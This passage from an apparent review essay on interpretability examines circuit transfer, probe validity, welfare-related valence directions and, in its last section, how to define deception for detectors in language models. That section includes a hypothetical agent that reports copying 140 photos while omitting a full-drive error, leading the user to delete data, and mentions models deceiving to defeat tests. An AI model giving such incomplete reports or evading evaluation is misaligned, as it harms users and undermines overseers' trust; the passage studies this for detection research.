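When only one circuit transfers, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not handle sums of three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, compared prompts containing names with prompts that used letters instead. Another, in Llama, compared sentences about three people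 with sentences that had an extra clause about a phone call. The other three compared questions about the last of the eight boxes with questions about an earlier one.

Some of these failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for the third box scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth box, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. Other failures were slight. The circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, while the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98. The threshold accounts for chance variation in the choice of test prompts but not in the search, which doesn't always find the best circuit even for the prompts it uses. In GPT-2, a circuit found using sentences about two people scored 0.68 on sentences about three, while the circuit found using the three-person sentences scored only 0.56.

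Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by how the model processes them. They record which edges matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar records using a standard algorithm, and search for a circuit in each group. This method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, although the researchers had specified the number of groups. In the other 129 pairs, its groups showed no consistently clearer pattern than random groups.

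The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right. The method still relies on human categories at the start, because someone has to choose the prompts. But a researcher who starts with "box questions" can use it to discover that the category may be too broad.

### Large parts and small parts

All of these circuits are made of whole attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are large pieces of a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated the same searches with both large and small pieces. It studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, and easy and hard science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

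For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they found the 10 per cent of the model's parts that mattered most. A part belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then measured two properties:

- Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's important parts that belong to the task's circuit.
- Specificity is how much more a task suffers from the removal of its own circuit than from the removal of the other tasks' circuits, measured in percentage points of accuracy.

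When the parts were whole heads and MLPs, the circuits had a median consistency of 88.6 per cent, but their specificity was only 0.7 points. For example, removing the circuit for Boolean logic hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition did. When the parts were individual neurons in the MLPs, specificity rose to 29.4 points, but consistency fell to 3.9 per cent.

The large parts have low specificity partly because there are so few to choose from. The smallest of the models, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10 per cent is about 23 of them. Nearly all the parts in its circuits were MLPs, of which it has only 26. Two circuits of that size will almost inevitably share most of their parts, even if the tasks have nothing in common. On average, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The high consistency is weak evidence that each task has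 one mechanism, because an MLP that is necessary for every prompt will appear in every circuit.

Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed the parts that belonged to addition's circuit but not to another task's, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the parts exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

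The two levels of detail give different answers because a coarse description leaves out many of the differences between capabilities, while a fine one includes incidental differences between uses of the same capability. Both can be accurate, but neither is much use for deciding whether a capability corresponds to one mechanism. That requires a description detailed enough to distinguish capabilities and general enough to ignore incidental variation. Li and Subramani tried sparse-autoencoder features in one model as a possible middle level, but these behaved much like neurons.

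A researcher who looks at attention heads and MLPs could conclude that addition and science questions use one capability, while one who looks at neurons could conclude that even two addition problems use different capabilities, but both should distrust their conclusions.

### One function and two algorithms

A description can also give more or less detail about what the parts do. The clearest example comes from small networks that add numbers. Nanda and colleagues had found that one such network turned the numbers into angles, as on a dial, and added the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Some used this "clock" method, while others used a new method that the researchers called the "pizza".

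The pizza method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock face, where the answer is the remainder after division by 12:

1. The network places the two numbers on the dial, as in the clock method.
2. It takes the point halfway between them. For 1 and 5, this lies in the direction of 3. For 2 and 4, it does too.
3. All pairs with the same answer have their halfway points on one line through the centre. The line through 3 and 9 means 6, which is the answer for 1 + 5, for 2 + 4, and for 9 + 9. The network only has to work out which line the point is nearest to.

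The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the method can't tell the two sums apart, even though the answers are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several dials, with the numbers in a different order on each. One network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one dial and 91.4 per cent with three.

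To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues worked out the score that each would give to a candidate answer *c* when adding *a* and *b*:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The constant *w* sets the spacing of the numbers on the dial. When *c* is the right answer, the last factor is 1 in both formulas. The clock method should therefore give the right answer the same score for every sum, whereas the pizza method should give it a lower score as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial. In a network without working attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each dial, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The clock method requires multiplication, which attention makes easier. As the researchers varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched sharply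 from one method to the other, and some used neither.

The two networks are a clear case of multiple realisation. Arithmetic defines addition precisely, so a vague definition can't explain why their methods differ. Knowing that both networks can do modular addition is enough to predict their answers, but predicting which sums a network will answer with the lowest confidence requires knowing its method.

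Even here, the number of mechanisms depends on how they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number. One group therefore narrows the answer to a few candidates, and several groups together narrow it to one.

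A description can cover both networks without being informative, as "adds numbers" does, because it doesn't explain how they add. The remainder description is more informative because it predicts something about the neurons. A realist could use it to argue that the networks share one mechanism, but anyone predicting the networks' confidence still needs to treat them separately.

### The same tasks in different models

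The adding networks were built for a single task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for a similar variety in three general language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The models had to identify indirect objects, choose a later year, continue a series such as the days of the week, and remember which person lives in which city.

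Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, then removed them and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads in the same layers. When the task was to identify the indirect object, a different type of head mattered most in each model. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. In OLMo, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name and make it less likely as the answer lowered accuracy by 32 points. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the correct name lowered it by 18 points.

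The study also gives a reason not to name heads by what they attend to. Pythia has heads that attend to the correct name, as a theory of the task would predict, but removing them raised its accuracy by 7 points. On the question about cities, removing five promising heads raised its accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent.

Xu concludes that the question "what is the circuit for capability X" is malformed for models of this size, because it assumes a single answer. He compares it to asking for "the protein for vision", when vertebrates, octopuses and insects use different proteins to see.

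The evidence doesn't support a conclusion this broad. Xu tested four tasks on three models, with only one training run of each model, and acknowledges that some of the differences might disappear or change if the same models were retrained. He also emphasises that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with the same size of effect, but that is a demanding standard for agreement. If we ignore the size of the effect, five of the twelve had the same main type, heads that attend to the previous token. Xu also reports that GPT-2 can't do the indirect-object task, with 13 per cent accuracy, whereas Rai and colleagues report about 99 per cent on very similar prompts. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results for the other three models, but it suggests that details of the prompts or scoring matter a great deal.

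The study does give researchers reason not to assume that a circuit from one model will explain another. Whether one capability corresponds to one mechanism becomes a well-formed question again if researchers specify a model, a task and a type of part, much as in Kim's local reductions.

### What this means for the three views

If a capability category covers several mechanisms, strict realists have a problem. They must either find a coarser description under which the mechanisms count as one, as with the remainder theorem, or restrict the term to one type of system. Defenders of the behavioural view have much less of a problem, though they should expect predictions based on one model to fail more often in another. Revisionists have a reason to split the category if the mechanisms lead to differences that matter. The difference between the clock and pizza algorithms, for example, matters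 to someone studying errors but not to a user who just wants the right remainder.

A revisionist who follows Craver's rule might want to merge categories that share parts. To justify merging two tasks, the revisionist would need to find parts that these two share and most others don't, and that do the same job in both. Parts that every task needs are no reason to merge any two in particular, just as a power cut that stops both the lifts and the lights in an office block doesn't show that lifting and lighting are one function. A realist can also accept a good deal of sharing, because the same MLPs could take part in different computations.

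For the behavioural view, shared parts are mainly a practical concern. Li and Subramani point out that some methods of editing a model's knowledge change whole weight matrices, which may support many other tasks. An evaluator who retests only the edited capability could miss damage to the model's performance on those tasks.

None of these experiments studied reasoning as a whole, theory of mind, or deception. If a task as narrow as choosing between two names has several mechanisms, we should expect at least as many for "reasoning" at the same level of detail. But that wouldn't show that "reasoning" is a bad category, just as finding both the Clock and Pizza algorithms doesn't show that "addition" is one.

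### A bad category or a crude method

Finding several circuits for one capability may reflect a problem with the category or with the search. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for using the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all the other edges set to zero. By repeating the search, the researchers found 20 good circuits, and they also found one with just three edges.

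The researchers conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, working in parallel. The evidence is also compatible with the search finding sets of edges that can do the task in isolation but that the full model doesn't rely on. When the researchers removed circuit A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance for a choice between two names. This removed 96 of circuit B's edges but left the other 1,193 in place. If B were a working mechanism in the normal model, one might expect it to have kept accuracy up, unless it depended on the 96 missing edges or the rest of the network interfered with it.

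On either explanation, low overlap doesn't discredit the category, because both circuits came from the same prompts. The choice of search method can affect the resulting circuit even more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate which parts matter, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

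An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to test a category suspected of being too broad. One example is the box questions, where a model may handle early and late boxes differently.

1. The researcher first tries her search on small networks whose mechanisms she already knows, some with one procedure for all the boxes and some with two. If the search reports two mechanisms where there is one, it is too crude.
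2. In the language model, she runs the search many times on fresh samples of early-box questions, and again on late-box questions, using more than one method. She then compares how often circuits transfer within each type and between the types. If they fail about equally often, the search is to blame.
3. If they fail much more often between the types, she switches off the parts that are special to early boxes in the full model, and tests it on new questions. Its accuracy should fall on early boxes and hold up on late ones. Switching off the parts special to late boxes should do the opposite.
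4. She repeats this with larger and smaller parts, and in copies of the model that started from different random weights.

A division that survived all this would be good evidence of two mechanisms. But to show that "box questions" is a bad category, she would also have to find that what people learn about one type of question doesn't hold for the other. For example, irrelevant objects might confuse the model about early boxes but not late ones, or extra training on one type might not improve its answers to the other.

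Rai and colleagues have already done part of the second step by measuring the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same dataset. Testing whether those circuits also transfer would help show how many of the 100 failures came from the search.

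## Does an internal direction represent the concept it is named after?

A circuit must reproduce the answers to a particular task, which limits what researchers can reasonably call it, but the name of a direction in activation space is often supported only by a test score. For example, if a probe accurately separates positive reviews from negative ones, a researcher may call its direction the sentiment direction. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence for that name, because a probe can classify every example correctly while also responding to something other than sentiment.

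### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves this using an example with only two yes-or-no attributes. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let the target, *T*, be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service. Let *N* be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticises the food. Klein calls *N* a nuisance, an attribute that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Here the two are correlated because people who like the service often like the food too. A pure score equals *T*, and a mixed score equals *T* + 0.5*N*.

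| Service | Food | Pure score, *T* | Mixed score, *T* + 0.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised | Praised | 1 | 1.5 |
| Praised | Criticised | 1 | 1 |
| Criticised | Praised | 0 | 0.5 |
| Criticised | Criticised | 0 | 0 |

The mixed score is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every review that criticises it. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one and have an AUROC of 1, so no test of accuracy on labelled reviews can distinguish them, however many reviews it uses. But if someone rewrites a review to criticise the food and leaves the comments on service unchanged, the mixed score falls by 0.5 and the pure score stays the same.

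What the mixed score lacks is discriminant validity, because it still depends on the food once the service is held fixed.

To see how much this matters in practice, Klein trained probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings:

- praise for the service in restaurant reviews, with praise for the food as the nuisance;
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with the person's gender as the nuisance;
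- negative opinions in Amazon product reviews, with words such as "not" and "never" as the nuisance;
- negative opinions in Amazon reviews again, with first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the nuisance.

In each setting, each model had 70 standard probes that differed in layer and training method. In the main experiment, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90 per cent of the training examples. Klein then used new texts edited to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had already edited the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset, and a language model edited the other texts, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. One of these models had also written the biography and Amazon edits, so the check was not fully independent. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

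Klein measured nuisance sensitivity by dividing the average change in a probe's score after these edits by the average gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means changing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target would. Among nine probes of Qwen with statistically equivalent accuracy on the restaurant reviews, sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. So even for the least sensitive probe, rewriting the comments on food moved the "service" score more than halfway towards the opposite class. The range was 0.09 to 0.42 for the biographies, 0.11 to 0.22 for first-person words, and 0.03 to 0.12 for negation. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

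The rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting, so more accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't identify the less sensitive ones either. On the restaurant reviews, all the near-best probes responded fully to edits to the service comments, regardless of how they responded to edits to the food comments.

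Most of the problem came from the training data. First-person words are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews, but probes learned to rely on them when Klein chose training examples in which they accompanied negative opinions. When the nuisance was unrelated to the target in training, the net effect nearly vanished for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but some of Qwen's probes on the restaurant reviews kept a sensitivity of up to 0.28. One reason is that the models' internal directions for service and food are similar, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced training data may not fully separate them.

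Klein concludes only that accuracy does not reliably show whether a probe ignores a particular nuisance variable, not that probes are invalid. A probe that ignores food might still respond to the price of the meal, which nobody tested. The experiments examine what a probe's score tracks in the text, but they do not establish what the model does with that information.

### A probe for types of reasoning

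In Klein's training data, the nuisance agreed with the target nine times out of ten. When researchers look for types of reasoning inside a model, the agreement is often perfect, because they take each type from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used this common design deliberately, with 250 questions for each of three types:

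| Type of reasoning | Dataset | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: what must follow from the premises | LogiQA 2.0 | A passage and four options |
| Induction: generalising from observed patterns | ARC-Challenge | A science question and four options |
| Abduction: finding the best explanation | αNLI | Two observations and two options |

At layer 32 of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe for the dataset necessarily did equally well, because the two probes had the same labels. A probe could also separate LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, although both have four answer options, so the number of options was not the only clue.

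Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effects of format. They used regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They conclude that format explained the whole separation.

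This conclusion doesn't follow. Since each dataset contained one type of reasoning, subtracting whatever the dataset predicts also subtracts whatever the type of reasoning predicts. The accuracy would have collapsed even if the model had three separate mechanisms. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have removed genuine signal. They leave the fairer test, controlling only for the number of options and response length, to future work.

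Their steering experiment avoids this problem but is small. They tested the model on at most 15 questions it had previously got wrong, while pushing its activations from the average for one type of reasoning towards the average for another. The model got 40.0 per cent of them right, compared with 31.7 per cent when the push was in a random direction. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (*p* = 0.286). With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

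The probe's perfect accuracy was not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, and whether it does remains open. A better test would use the same format and subject for all three types. For example, after a short story about a burglary, one question could ask what follows from the alarm company's rules and another for the most likely explanation of the broken window.

The direction can also depend on the instructions around a question. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, compared prompts that presented a task as an evaluation with prompts that presented the same task as ordinary use. Two separate halves of the tasks gave almost identical directions when the pair of wordings was the same (cosine 0.9995). Different pairs of wordings gave directions about 68 degrees apart (cosine 0.37). A researcher who repeated an experiment on new tasks but kept the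 same wording would wrongly conclude that the direction was stable.

### A direction for good and bad outcomes

These problems matter more when a direction is named after something morally important. In 2026 several groups reported directions or components for emotion, pain and reward in language models, which might bear on whether a model's welfare deserves consideration. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a direction for valence, which is how good or bad something is for the one it happens to.

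In one experiment, language models moved through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carried the model onto a tile that either added 15 points to its score or subtracted 15. In half the runs, an announcement three moves earlier identified the tile. In the main comparison, the model also received a "receipt" after the wind, showing its score change as a number or in a sentence. The valence direction was the difference between the average activations after good and bad outcomes. If the direction represents the valence of the outcome, it should give the same reading for the same outcome, however the model learned of it.

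Li and colleagues looked for four kinds of evidence:

- Convergent: readings should agree across ways of reporting the outcome. They mostly did. A direction found with numerical receipts kept at least 87 per cent of its above-chance performance on verbal ones.
- Discriminant: an announcement should make no difference once the model knows the outcome. It made a large difference. A direction found in announced runs kept only 24 to 55 per cent of its above-chance performance in unannounced runs with the same numerical receipt.
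- Nomological: the readings should relate to other quantities as valence would. In three of the four models, the gap between good and bad grew as an announced wind approached, but in the fourth it shrank. The direction also added little to predictions of the points still to come.
- Causal: the model's moves should depend on the direction. In Qwen3-4B, the main model, adding it changed 3.8 per cent of moves, while random directions changed at most 1 per cent each. Removing it at one layer left the effect of the announcements almost intact.

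Each percentage is the share of its above-chance performance that a direction kept. In the discriminant result for Qwen3-4B, for example, the direction from announced runs had an AUROC of 0.830 on other announced runs and 0.580 on unannounced ones. Guessing gives 0.5, so the direction kept 0.080 / 0.330, or 24 per cent.

To find out why, Li and colleagues replayed recorded runs and swapped single sentences. Swapping the announcements of good and bad tiles slightly reversed the average gap between good and bad readings after the wind. Swapping the sentence about where the model had landed changed the gap by only 18 per cent. In these replays the landing sentence gave only coordinates, so it's not surprising that the announcement mattered more. The runs with receipts are better evidence, because there the model received the score either way. The direction apparently reflects the earlier announcement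 as well as the outcome, so the same 15 points get a different reading when there was no announcement.

Whether this counts against calling it a valence direction depends on what valence is. If valence is the value of the result, the announcement is a confound. But on some psychological theories, how people feel about an outcome depends on what they expected, and a surprise win may please them more than one they had counted on. In that case, the outcome's history is part of what the direction should represent. Li and colleagues therefore reject only the claim that the direction measures an outcome's valence regardless of its history.

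Li and colleagues' results bear most directly on a claim by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who reported earlier in 2026 that training in mazes recruits a "functional welfare axis" in language models. Li and colleagues repeated that training on Qwen3-4B. After training, their own direction predicted future points much better, and removing it at three layers weakened the effect of announcements by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before training. But when moved from announced to unannounced runs, it still kept only 40 per cent of its above-chance performance. A direction extracted with Han's published procedure kept 75 per cent after training, so the objection has less force against the original axis.

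Li and colleagues also mention a study of emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues, a "pain axis" reported by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, and a reward system that Xu and colleagues compare to dopamine. Li and colleagues did not run their check on any of these, and all three might pass it. But anyone who wants to use such a direction to monitor a model's welfare would need to run the same kind of check.

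### Readable, used and steerable

Adding the valence direction changed what the model did, but the model hardly seemed to rely on that direction before the maze training. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing such findings by stating an estimand, the exact quantity a method targets. Let *h* be a model's activations and *m* a measure of its output, such as whether it refuses a request. E is an average over prompts, and "do" marks a change the researcher makes.

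| Property of the concept | Question | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can a probe predict the concept from *h*? | The probe's AUROC on new examples |
| Used | Does the normal output depend on this information? | E[*m*] − E[*m* given do(*h* without the information)] |
| Steerable | Does adding a direction *v* change the output? | E[*m* given do(*h* + *αv*)] − E[*m*] |

A probe might predict almost perfectly whether a model will refuse a request by detecting that the request mentions weapons, even if the refusal depends on something else. Removing that information from the model's activations would test whether the refusal depends on it. Adding a direction tests only whether it can change the output, because a large enough addition can do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

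Experiments show that a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports on directions that predict when a model will give in. In one small model, the direction predicted this significantly better than chance, with a probe score of 0.632, but removing it didn't change the model's behaviour. In another model, removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced how often the model gave in by 4.8 percentage points. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied the realisation effect, people's tendency to take different risks after cashing in a loss than after a loss on paper, and found information that could be read from a model but not used to steer it.

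In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe in Gemma-2-9B, a truth direction of the kind that Bürger and his co-authors had found. They told the model to answer incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction into features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both measures reversed up to 27 per cent of the answers, while removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe reversed about 6 per cent.

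This contrast is partly built in, because Tiwari and colleagues picked the shared features for their influence on the answer. A more informative result is that removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared ones. The reading changed a lot while the model's answers mostly stayed the same. However, their alignment ranking ignored how active each feature was. When they accounted for this, removing the probe's main features reversed 17.6 per cent of answers instead of 6.1 per cent, so the probe and the model have more in common than the first comparison suggests.

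There is also a mathematical reason why the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose that two activations are each 1 higher, on average, for true statements than for false ones. Within each group, the activations vary independently, with variances of 1 and 9. The best linear probe gives the noisier activation a ninth of the weight of the other. But to make the activations for a false statement resemble those for a true one, a researcher has to add 1 to both.

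Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes,

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹Δ*μ*,

where Δ*μ* is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes the variation within the classes, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a direction suited to reading, and a very large one gives Δ*μ* itself. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to Δ*μ* than reading did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe direction that steers badly may therefore still belong to a concept that the model uses.

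Intervening on part of a model to test whether the model uses it can give misleading results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers remove attention heads, later parts of the model can compensate, which makes the heads look less important than they are. An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch impairs its singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so the sudden silencing evidently disrupts other regions too.

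Even if a researcher overcomes these problems and finds a direction that is readable, used and steerable, its name can still be wrong. A model that recommends restaurants might rely on the mixed score, *T* + 0.5*N*. A probe could read this score, removing it would change the recommendations, and adding it would make them warmer. "Service" would still be a poor label, because the score blends service and food. Interventions on activations show what a direction does, but researchers still need edits like Klein's to find out what it responds to.

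Papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and it relied on the usual meanings of verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use more loosely.

### Choosing better probes and tracing their scores

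None of this is a reason to give up on probes. Klein found that researchers can often choose a better one at little cost. Instead of taking the most accurate probe, they can take the one that does best on conflict cases, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. They can also train a probe after erasing the nuisance. To do this, they take reviews with the same verdict on the service, find how the average activations differ between those that praise the food and those that criticise it, and remove that difference. For Qwen, the nuisance sensitivities of the chosen probes were:

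| Setting | Most accurate probe | Best standard probe on conflict cases | Best on conflict cases, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, with food as the nuisance | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, with gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Opinion, with first-person words | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Opinion, with negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.007 with erased probes included. The method is imperfect because the best service probe still moved a third of the way when only the food changed. Conflict cases also can't catch every mixed score. In Klein's two-score example, a review that praises only the service gets a mixed score of 1, and one that praises only the food gets 0.5, so the ranking is still right. Real scores are noisy, so the narrower gap leads to more mistakes, which is why the selection helps in practice.

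Choosing probes this way requires someone to think of the nuisance first. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, offer a way to find candidates. They adapt the circuit tracing that Anthropic researchers used on Claude's rhymes, but start from a probe's score instead of a word that the model might produce:

1. They calculate the probe's score for a prompt, which measures how far the activations point in the probe's direction.
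2. They trace which features raised or lowered that score, and through which connections.
3. They read the texts that activate the most important features.

Several of the features they found in Gemma-2-2B had little to do with the concept the probe was named after. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the subject matter. One feature for truthfulness responded to the names of cities and countries, which were common in the test statements. One feature for reasoning appeared in 71 prompts that required several steps and in none that required simple recall, but it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, as in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, so the feature may only reflect the phrasing of the questions in one dataset.

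Removing features confirmed that the tracing had found causes of at least some probes' scores. Removing the features that mattered only to the toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. The truthfulness probe's score fell less, from 41.9 to 29.8, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B it didn't fall at all.

Palit and colleagues go too far in inferring that models represent concepts and produce words through separate circuits, because the next word often doesn't depend on the concept. A model that has just read a toxic comment may continue with "the" whether or not it detected the toxicity, and use that information a sentence later. Like the Anthropic researchers, Palit and colleagues also replace parts of the model with trained substitutes, so they can't find anything the substitutes fail to capture.

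Researchers can use tracing to find a possible nuisance that nobody had thought of, then use editing to test it. After finding the comparison feature, a researcher could write pairs of questions that require the same steps, with "formal or casual" wording in only one question of each pair. If her reasoning probe gives the two versions different scores, she can balance the wording in her training data, erase it, or keep the probe and call it a detector of comparative questions.

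A researcher using these methods has to decide for herself what counts as a nuisance. Klein treats negation as separate from a reviewer's opinion, but notes that replacing "not good" with "bad" can make the opinion stronger. The boundary is much less clear for reasoning. If the probe's score rises whenever a question requires comparing two things, she has to decide whether comparison is a nuisance or an example of reasoning.

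## Can deception and intention be studied inside a model without agreed definitions?

Whether comparing two things counts as reasoning matters mainly to researchers, but many more people have a stake in whether an AI agent's report counts as deception, because evidence of deception can affect whether a developer releases a model and how governments regulate it. Interpretability researchers hope to detect deception from a model's activations before it does harm. To train or test a detector, they first have to label some examples as deceptive, and those labels depend on how they define deception.

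### Three definitions and one report

Williams and colleagues set out the standard philosophical view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing her to believe something false. Lying means telling someone something false that you don't believe. A footballer who feints deceives without lying, and a novelist writes false sentences without doing either. Because philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions, some researchers prefer weaker definitions. Under one, a model deceives if it makes false statements. Under another, it deceives if users predictably misunderstand its answers, whatever process produced those answers.

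Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the holiday photos on her phone to an online drive so that she can free up space. The log shows 200 photos. The agent copies 140 of them, gets an error message because the drive is full, tries again and gets the same message. It then tells the user, "I've copied 140 photos to the folder 'Summer'." She doesn't remember how many she had, so she deletes them all from her phone.

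| Definition of deception | Is the report deceptive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | No | The folder does contain 140 photos |
| Misleading effect | Yes | The user thinks all her photos are safe |
| Intent to mislead | The log doesn't settle it | It depends on why the agent left out the error |

None of these definitions is stricter than the others in every case. If the agent had repeated a faulty tool's report that all 200 photos were on the drive, its own report would be deceptive by the first two definitions but not by the third.

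Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want detectors to find intentional deception, because a model that knew it was undergoing tests could deceive intentionally to defeat them. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would play differently if she thought he had seen her cards.

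The agent with the photos might resemble the opossum. It may have learned in training to list its achievements and leave out error messages, because people gave cheerful reports higher ratings. Or it might resemble the poker player, and have left out the error so that the user would think the job was done. To find out, a researcher could rerun the task with a user who says at the start that she has 200 photos and knows the drive is nearly full. An agent with a habit would probably still leave out the error, but one trying to create a false belief would have much less reason to.

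Smith and colleagues recommend this type of test but warn that it is hard to apply to language models, because a new prompt can change what a model believes or lead it to play a part. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, which contradicted the facts in its prompt, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt the model was trying to fool anyone. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

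They also consider looking only for known falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce in experiments than intentional deception, but researchers still have to know what the model believes. A detector for known falsehoods would also miss the report about the photos, because everything in it is true. The user could address this by asking whether any photos were left behind, so that the agent had to admit it or say something false.

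### Warnings from chimpanzees

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that the terms for human traits and motives used to describe AI failures, such as deception, scheming and self-preservation, are underspecified. These terms come from descriptions of human minds and have no agreed formal definition, so each group of researchers measures something different under the same word. For example, two benchmarks for "situational awareness" have little in common, since one consists of tasks on a Linux computer and the other mostly of questions. "Intention" is especially troublesome because deception and power-seeking are both defined in terms of it. The same output could come from an unclear instruction, a role the model is playing, a learned habit of finishing tasks, or a real internal goal.

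Gupta and colleagues offer, as examples, two definitions of deception that can classify the same behavior differently. The first is systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. The second is making false statements that increase the model's reward when it has access to the truth. An agent that regularly kept quiet about failed uploads would be deceptive by the first definition but not by the second. Gupta and colleagues ask each study to state its definition. This would make individual studies clearer, but readers still couldn't combine the results of two studies that used different definitions.

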